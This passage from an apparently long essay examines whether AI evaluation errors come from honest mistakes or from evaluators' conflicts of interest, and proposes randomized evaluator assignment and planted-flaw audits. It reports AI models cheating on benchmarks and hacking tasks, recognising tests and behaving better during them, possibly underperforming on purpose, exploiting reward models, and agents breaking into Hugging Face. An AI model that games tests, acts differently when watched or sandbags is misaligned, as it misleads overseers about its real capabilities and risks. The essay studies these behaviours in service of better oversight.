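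A well-known benchmark therefore had large errors in both directions, and the errors affected rival developers as well as OpenAI. That is good evidence of honest error. It is less clear whether the scores were too high or too low overall, because OpenAI looked for faulty tests only among problems that o3 often failed. Tests that accept wrong answers would mostly belong to problems that o3 passed. Uneven checking like this can bias a developer's results without anyone intending it.

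OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. It later reported that the best models' scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and it audited that benchmark too. According to The Decoder, the audit found that roughly 30% of the tasks were flawed, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

The high scores on this benchmark are odd, because no model could have scored much above 70% if the flawed tasks had been impossible. A score of 80.3% means the model passed at least a third of the flawed tasks. Some of those tasks were probably vague enough to pass with a lucky guess, but the model may also have copied solutions. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the history of the software projects.

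Weak methods are common well beyond coding. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks. Almost all of the papers had at least one weakness. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Of the papers that defined what they were measuring, 47.8% used a contested definition, which is common for ideas such as "harmlessness".

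One of their examples shows how a reasonable choice can inflate scores. Exams that forbid calculators use numbers that are easy to work with, so a benchmark that borrows questions from one will overstate how well a model handles larger numbers, regardless of who runs it.

When two reviewers read the same paper, they agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Bean and colleagues did not measure whether the weaknesses made scores too high or too low. But the papers they reviewed offer tests for anyone to use, and most were not written to judge a paying client's model, so fees are unlikely to explain faults this common.

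### How to count a model that cheats

Newer tests give a model a long task and let it work on a computer for hours. The model can sometimes find a way to get the marks without doing the task, a problem that multiple-choice tests didn't have.

METR (2026) ran into this problem when it tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted that cheating.

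| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

In a hypothetical evaluation of ten tasks, a model succeeds honestly on four, fails three and cheats on three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator leaves those tasks out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The effect on a time horizon is larger because the estimate depends heavily on a few very long tasks. When METR left out the attempts that involved cheating, it had no data for several of those tasks.

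METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, though the same evaluator calculated both from the same runs. The gap is due entirely to differences in method, as it was with GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores.

A conflict of interest could still influence which figure an evaluator puts first. On a test of dangerous capabilities, the lowest figure suits the developer, and METR's standard rule produces the lowest. But METR already had the rule, published all three figures and accepted no payment for the work. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on its private information. METR says that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions or tone, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

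The more important weakness is that METR then concluded that the model was not far ahead of others, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That conclusion may well be right. But when a new method fails, an independent evaluator may have to rely on the developer's own figures, and any bias in them affects the independent result too.

In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in every model it checked. In the tests, a model must find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system. The institute counted a model as cheating if it attacked something outside the task or did something the rules forbade. CyberScoop lists the five models as OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview.

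More capable models did not clearly cheat more or less often. AISI thinks cheating depends substantially on how a developer trains a model, not only on the model's raw ability. When AISI asked the models about their conduct, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating.

AISI used another language model to look for cheating and treats the resulting counts as minimums, because the model may miss cases. Staff also read the transcripts behind all of AISI's published capability results, and AISI knows of no case in which successful cheating inflated those results. This is reassuring about cheating that a human reader would recognise, but it can't rule out methods that nobody noticed.

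AISI also set up one task wrongly, leaving it with no honest solution, and a model that kept trying to cheat on it set off a security alert. If AISI had simply recorded that run as a failure, its own error would have made the model look less capable. AISI receives no fees from developers, so this was an honest mistake.

Successful cheating raises the raw score. On a coding test this makes the developer look better, but on a hacking test it makes the model look more dangerous. Cheating therefore does not consistently favour the developer, which helps to distinguish it from a conflict of interest.

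Models also cheat on tasks outside software and hacking. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, examined 2,385 recorded runs on 15 benchmarks for AI agents. In 67% of the runs on a set of science questions, they found signs that the model had used a shortcut. Where they could compare scores with and without the shortcut, it raised the score by between 0.45 and 1 point. In the example they describe, 1 point is full marks.

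Those figures need some care because Shao and colleagues count shortcuts that break no rule, such as handing in a published solution when the task was supposed to test discovery. They also used a language model as the judge, and could measure the effect only where a suitable comparison existed. Their general argument is still convincing. A more realistic test gives the model more files, tools and feedback, and each of these can let it earn marks without the ability being tested.

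### Models that recognise the test

Some honest errors do consistently favour the developer. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate p when it thinks it is in ordinary use, and at a lower rate q when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share r of the tests, then:

- measured misbehaviour = (1 − r)p + rq
- leniency = p − measured misbehaviour = r(p − q)

Results are too lenient if the model behaves better in tests that it recognises. For example, if p is 10%, q is 1% and the model recognises 60% of the tests, evaluators will measure 4.6% misbehaviour, which is 5.4 points too low. Running more tests of the same kind would make the 4.6% estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

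This error can also look like progress. If the next version misbehaves just as often in ordinary use but recognises 80% of the tests, the measured rate falls to 2.8%. The developer could then report in good faith that misbehaviour had fallen by more than a third.

One-sided error is therefore not enough to show a conflict of interest. The safety results for several such models would all favour the developer even if no evaluator had been paid. Comparing paid and unpaid evaluators would still help, because the error cancels out when both use the same tests on the same model.

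Models sometimes recognise tests, as Apollo found with Gemini 4 Argon. METR saw "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the evaluation environment. It is harder to tell how much this changes the results. A model can mention that it may be in a test and then behave as it would have anyway, so counting such remarks can at best help estimate r and can't be used to estimate p − q.

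If models hid their abilities in tests, capability results would be lenient in the same way, but there is less evidence that this happens. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the law firm CMS's summary of an AISI report, says that models can deliberately underperform when prompted to, but that AISI had no evidence of them doing so spontaneously. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that a review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR judge deliberate underperformance unlikely. Both findings concern older models than those in use now.

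METR thought that any worse tendencies in GPT-5.6 Sol would probably have come to light, because the model's cheating was fairly obvious and OpenAI had caught other incidents through its monitoring and shared them. METR might worry more about a future model that showed far fewer problems, because that model could have learned to avoid detection.

That reasoning is sensible, but it makes safety results hard to use as evidence. A very clean result could mean that the model is safe, that it recognised the tests or that the evaluator was lenient. An evaluator that wants to keep a client also has little reason to make its tests more realistic, because doing so is expensive and tends to produce worse results for the developer. The conflict of interest would then prolong an error that began honestly.

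### Whether errors shrink as tests age

Some honest errors do shrink with experience. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that Epoch AI tested the model GLM-4.6 through 15 companies that host it. Its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, ranged from around 80% to below 40%. Hosts tended to run newer models worse than established ones, as expected if hosts learn from their mistakes. These errors also made the developer look bad, which a conflict of interest would not do.

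Coding benchmarks have not improved so steadily. OpenAI's first review removed many faulty problems from SWE-bench, but its audit about 18 months later implies that at least 82 of the 500 it kept, or 16%, were still flawed. In the newer SWE-Bench Pro, roughly 30% of tasks were flawed. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since OpenAI searched only part of the older benchmark, but they don't suggest that designers had learned to avoid such faults.

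Some faults have also recurred. The coding model IQuest-Coder beat much larger models on SWE-bench because someone had left later versions of the software in the test environment, and the model read the solutions there. Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro because models were also copying from the projects' history.

As a benchmark ages, people find and correct its mistakes, but its questions and answers also spread, and developers learn what scores well. Errors that lower scores should therefore become less common, while errors that raise them may become more common. An old benchmark could end up consistently overstating models' abilities even though its designers were careful and nobody paid them to be lenient.

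Experience with an evaluation method helps the people being evaluated as well as the evaluators. Issuers may have benefited in this way in credit ratings too. Ashcraft and colleagues mention reports that New York's attorney general was investigating whether eight large issuers had manipulated their ratings, partly by working out how the agencies' models behaved.

In the worked example, errors had an 80% chance of falling mostly on new capabilities if honest error were the only cause, and a 40% chance if there were a conflict, for a likelihood ratio of 0.5. The record of coding tests suggests that 80% is too high. At 50%, the ratio would be 0.8, so finding errors mainly on new capabilities would be much weaker evidence against a conflict. Contamination could also cause leniency on an old public benchmark, so such leniency is weaker evidence of a conflict than leniency on an old kind of bond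 would be.

When evaluators replace old tests quickly, they limit contamination but have less time to find mistakes. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) note that several popular benchmarks have had successors within two years and that some of those successors are already close to their limits. They propose adding a few long, realistic tasks that experts study closely. In their first trial, an AI agent built a simple app and got it into Apple's App Store with one avoidable human intervention.

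A trial like this can reveal an ability that a benchmark misses, but one success gives little idea of how often the agent would succeed. Experts must also decide how much credit the agent deserves when a person has helped, which leaves more room for judgement than a fixed answer key does. These evaluations could therefore avoid some of the old errors and still be easier for an evaluator with a conflict of interest to slant.

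## Experiments and records that would separate the two causes

All four signs come from evaluations that were not experiments. High fees, vague methods and new subjects tend to occur together, so leniency usually had an innocent explanation. An experimenter can separate these factors by changing only the evaluator's incentives. Economists have come close to doing this with pollution auditors.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

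Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. The factory usually hires and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator on a two-year trial at 473 factories. They chose about half of the factories at random for a reformed system with four changes:

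- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Other factories paid about 24,000 on average, well below the cost of a proper audit.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' measurements on unannounced visits, known as back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the back-checks.

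Near the end of the trial, the colleges also back-checked some factories audited under the ordinary system. Duflo and colleagues could then compare auditors' reports in both groups with measurements close to the truth.

| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings just below the legal limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just below the legal limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
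| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely put within the limit | 29% | 5% |

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the dust limit, while back-checks found that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, whereas faulty instruments would have scattered them on both sides of it.

The factories responded to the more honest audits by polluting less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest factories cut their water pollution. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. Part of the estimated drop comes from a few very high readings at factories under the ordinary system, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think the very high readings were genuine.

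The trial helps tell incentives from incompetence because many audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. A firm that didn't know how to measure pollution should have made the same mistakes under both systems. The same firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they worked under the reformed system.

In the error equation, the reform changed the incentives while M stayed the same. Auditors under the ordinary system understated pollution by 0.30 standard deviations, and the reform removed 0.21 of that, or about 70%. The rest could be method error or incentives that the reform didn't reach. The 70% is uncertain because the estimate falls to about half, with a wide margin of error, when the comparison is only within firms.

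The reform changed several of the auditors' incentives at once, so the trial can't show whether the factory's choice of auditor, the low fee or the lack of checks did the most harm. The ordinary fee was too low to pay for real measurements, so some auditors probably never took them. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which is some evidence that the bonus had its own effect, but Duflo and colleagues did not assign it at random. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that Gujarat's regulator issued guidelines in 2015 that require auditors to be assigned at random.

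A similar trial in AI would have a less reliable measure of the truth. A second chemist can test the same chimney and get close to the right answer, but a second evaluator of an AI model may repeat the first one's mistakes. A back-check would detect an evaluator that deliberately skewed its results, but not a model that recognised both tests and behaved well in each.

### Assigning evaluators by lottery

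The simplest version for AI would let developers choose their evaluators for half of a group of models and assign qualified evaluators by lottery for the other half. If fees and access were the same in both halves, the difference in leniency would be the effect of letting developers choose. That effect includes both developers shopping for a lenient evaluator and evaluators being lenient in the hope of being chosen again. A lottery also prevents developers from picking evaluators whose harnesses happen to suit their models.

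An experimenter could separate choice from payment by varying both. The table gives invented results for average leniency, in points.

| | Developer pays | Central fund pays |
|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses the evaluator | 6 | 5 |
| Lottery chooses the evaluator | 2 | 1 |

In this example, letting the developer choose its evaluator adds four points and letting it pay adds one. The best remedy would then be a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select". MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports that Miles Brundage, head of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), has raised this option. If the figures were reversed, a central fund would matter more.

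Several proposals would create such a fund. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that leading AI companies pool their money, with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, starting the fund. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a clearinghouse that would both accredit and fund evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues want compulsory fees and a separate administrator that assigns and pays evaluators, with neither companies nor evaluators helping to run it. The compulsory version looks more independent, because companies can't threaten to stop paying. But if every developer joined at once, there would be none left outside the fund for comparison. A regulator could keep a comparison group by using a lottery to decide which models move to the fund first.

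### Two evaluators, one model

A paid and an unpaid evaluator could also test the same version of a model with the same harness and access, so that payment is the only planned difference. Neither should see the other's result until both have finished, or one might keep adjusting its setup until the scores matched.

A coin toss should decide which of the two gets the money, after both have agreed to work either way, so that the unpaid evaluator isn't simply one that refuses fees. The two should then swap roles on the next model. Suppose payment adds three points and evaluator B is always five points stricter than evaluator A:

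- Model 1, A paid: A scores 3 + 5 = 8 points above B.
- Model 2, B paid: B scores 3 − 5 = −2 points relative to A.

The effect of the payment is the average of 8 and −2, which is 3. Even this design would probably understate the influence of money, because the unpaid evaluator may hope for a contract later.

The term "double-blind" already has a different meaning in AI evaluation. In August 2026, AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that runs only code both sides have approved. MINT Research explains that Google couldn't see AVERI's test questions and AVERI couldn't see the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. This keeps a developer from training on the questions. It doesn't test whether payment causes leniency, because AVERI took no fee, there was no paid evaluator to compare it with, and AVERI published no score.

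The pilot also fell short of its design in places. AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services helped verify that the enclave was secure. Still, two evaluators could use the same kind of enclave to run identical hidden questions. The enclave reportedly adds less than 5% to computing costs, and most of the expense is for legal agreements and code review.

### Planting a flaw

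Comparing evaluators with each other can't reveal a mistake they share, but someone who deliberately builds a flaw into a model knows what a correct evaluation should find.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit errors in the automated systems that score answers during training, then asked four teams to investigate it without telling them about this objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. This suggests that poor access can make a capable evaluator miss a serious problem even without a conflict of interest. But with only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%, and the teams knew they were in an auditing exercise.

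To test for a conflict of interest as well, an experimenter would give the flawed models to paid and unpaid evaluators and log what each evaluator found. The invented results below are for 20 flawed models per group.

| Situation | Paid: found / reported | Unpaid: found / reported |
|---|---|---|
| Poor methods | 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 |
| Paid evaluators hold back findings | 15 / 9 | 15 / 15 |
| Paid evaluators find fewer flaws | 9 / 9 | 15 / 15 |

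The last row is the hardest to interpret. The paid evaluators may be less skilled, or they may have stopped looking once they had a result the client would like. Assigning the payment at random would distinguish these explanations, because the two groups would then be equally skilled on average.

Evaluators who know they are being tested will behave better than usual, as AI models may. Kalkar and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from forensic science, in which laboratories receive simulated cases among their routine work without knowing which ones. In AI this would need a developer's help, since an evaluator would notice an unfamiliar model from an unknown client. A planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose by accident, so a high detection rate doesn't guarantee that evaluators catch real problems.

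### Fixing the method in advance

Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators preregister the question, the model version, the methods and the evidence needed to reach a conclusion. Evaluators would have to justify later changes and report planned tests separately from exploratory ones.

Comparing paid and unpaid evaluators, with and without a registered plan, isolates the effect of choices they make after seeing a result. Suppose paid evaluators are six points lenient without a plan and two points lenient with one, while unpaid evaluators are two points lenient either way. Four points of the paid evaluators' leniency would then come from making those choices in the client's favour. The two points that remain in both groups look like method error.

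Even with preregistration, an evaluator could choose an easy test because it wants another contract. Preregistration also wouldn't improve a poor method, such as a hacking test with a token cap that is too low.

A shared test goes further because everyone has to use the same method. The US standards agency NIST has started a programme in which developers submit models for testing on the same unseen data with the same metrics, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). NIST will publish the results, which would be a useful comparison if the developers or their hired evaluators also reported scores on similar tasks.

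### How many evaluations it would take

For a comparison between two equal groups, the number of evaluations needed in each is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

where s is the standard deviation of leniency within each group and d is the bias to be detected. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a bias of size d.

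If the standard deviation is 8 points and the bias is 5, then n = 2 × 7.84 × 64/25, or about 40 evaluations per group. The number rises quickly for smaller biases.

| Bias to detect | Evaluations per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | about 40 | about 80 |
| 2.5 points | about 160 | about 320 |
| 1 point | about 1,000 | about 2,000 |

A study of 80 new evaluations is possible but would take a large coordinated effort, since the map of evaluations in 75 system cards found only about 166 by outside organizations. A study that could detect a one-point bias is not currently feasible. Experiments with planted flaws also need many trials, because each trial gives only a yes or a no. Telling a detection rate of 75% from one of 50% takes about 58 trials per group.

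These figures assume that the evaluations are independent, but AI has few evaluators. If four firms did ten evaluations each, and results from the same firm had a correlation of 0.3, their 40 evaluations would provide about as much information as 11 independent ones (40 divided by 1 + 9 × 0.3). A firm's habits cancel out if it works in both groups, as many of Gujarat's auditors did.

Having both a paid and an unpaid evaluator test each model requires the fewest evaluations. If their errors on the same model have a correlation of 0.75, about ten models would be enough to detect a five-point bias, or perhaps 12 after correcting for the small sample. A few developers and a government institute could organise these roughly two dozen evaluations within a year.

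Even ten is a lot for the deepest kind of evaluation, in which outsiders work inside a developer's offices with access like that of employees. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes only two so far. One METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents, and staff from METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI.

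### The records outsiders would need

Better records would make the four signs more informative, even without experiments. The most useful records would cover fees, access terms, unpublished results and the edits developers request. Several standards and laws would produce some of these records.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published a standard and checklist called AEF-1 in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of whole companies based on secure access to confidential information. An Illinois law passed in 2026, SB 315, requires large developers to have yearly audits from 2028.

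Other laws and bills would license private bodies, often called independent verification organizations, to check AI systems. Kalkar and colleagues report that Connecticut has approved a pilot with up to five of these organizations and that California enacted a voluntary scheme, SB 813, in September 2026. According to an essay in AI Frontiers, however, the California bill failed. The proposed federal FRONTIER AI Act would require very large developers to have a licensed verifier assess them every six months.

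Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, SB 315 allows no financial interest between auditor and developer except a fee that can't depend on the results. But the developer hires the auditor, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains, so the auditor still has a reason to seek repeat business. Banning other financial interests also doesn't show outsiders how large the fee is.

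Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 misses recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers, and lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. These gaps don't show that any result was lenient, but they could lead an analyst to count an evaluator as unpaid while one of its staff was weighing a lucrative offer from the developer. Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 can't prevent hopes of future access from influencing an evaluator.

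**Access terms.** According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, SB 315 requires developers to give auditors everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 people, calls on evaluators to be transparent about their access and the terms of their work. Kalkar and colleagues also propose that verifiers log their requests for more information and disclose what they could not assess.

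The limits on an evaluation can matter as much as the access evaluators get. METR spent six days at OpenAI after the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. MINT Research reports that the agreed scope excluded how the agents' behaviour had arisen during training. A reader who didn't know this could easily have taken METR's silence on the subject as reassurance.

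**Unpublished results.** The Illinois audits are compulsory, so a developer can't simply skip one when it expects a bad result. But the public will see less than the auditor does. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the developer must publish only a "high-level summary", within 30 days of receiving the report. The law also sets rules on keeping audit records, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and those records could help a later investigation.

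Brundage and colleagues propose giving full reports to company boards and executives, and sometimes to regulators. The plan from Kalkar and colleagues would be better for telling conflicts of interest from honest error, because an oversight body would receive every full report and could compare verifiers across many companies.

**Requested edits.** Charnock and colleagues would let developers redact sensitive information, but the evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction was material to its conclusions. Kalkar and colleagues would keep unresolved disputes in the assessment record. A log of every requested change would be more informative, but developers mainly look for errors that hurt them, so most requests would favour the developer even if all of them were correct. It would be better evidence of a conflict if an evaluator accepted weak requests from its clients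 and rejected equally weak ones from other developers.

None of these records can replace random assignment. If ten developers fell under the Illinois law, they would take eight years to produce 80 audits, and the developer would have hired the auditor in every one. The audits also check compliance with the law and the developer's own safety framework, and compliance findings are harder to turn into a measure of leniency than test scores are. Illinois could learn more by assigning auditors to half of the developers by lottery.

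### Insurance and the assumption behind it

Some proposed remedies assume that the cause is already known. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay the licensed verifiers that certify them, and proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer would have to pay the claims if it underestimated a developer's risk, so it would have a financial reason to assess that risk accurately.

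Having an insurer put its own money behind its assessment of an AI model is a sensible answer to a conflict of interest, but it helps much less if nobody knows how to measure the risk. AIG put its own money behind its CDO models and still lost heavily. An insurer that relied on the same tests as everyone else could make a similarly honest mistake about an AI model.

Insurance also gives a weak incentive against the largest harms, because an insurer can't lose more than it has. Suppose an insurer with $1 billion faces a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an accident that would cost $100 billion. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $1 million. It could also collect premiums for decades before an accident revealed that it had been too lenient. Regulators could demand more capital, though no insurer is likely to cover the worst cases in full.

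Insurers would have a reason to pay for better tests, so the scheme could also reduce honest error. For common harms, such as data leaks, claims would soon show whose assessments were accurate. Brundage and colleagues mention that insurers have asked governments to settle whether they may exclude AI risks from their policies, which suggests that at least some are not confident they can price those risks.

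A planted-flaw exercise could test the insurance proposal before a legislature adopted it. If insurers' assessors found flaws that evaluators hired by developers left out of their reports, the case for insurance would be strong. If both groups missed the same flaws, the money would be better spent on improving the tests.
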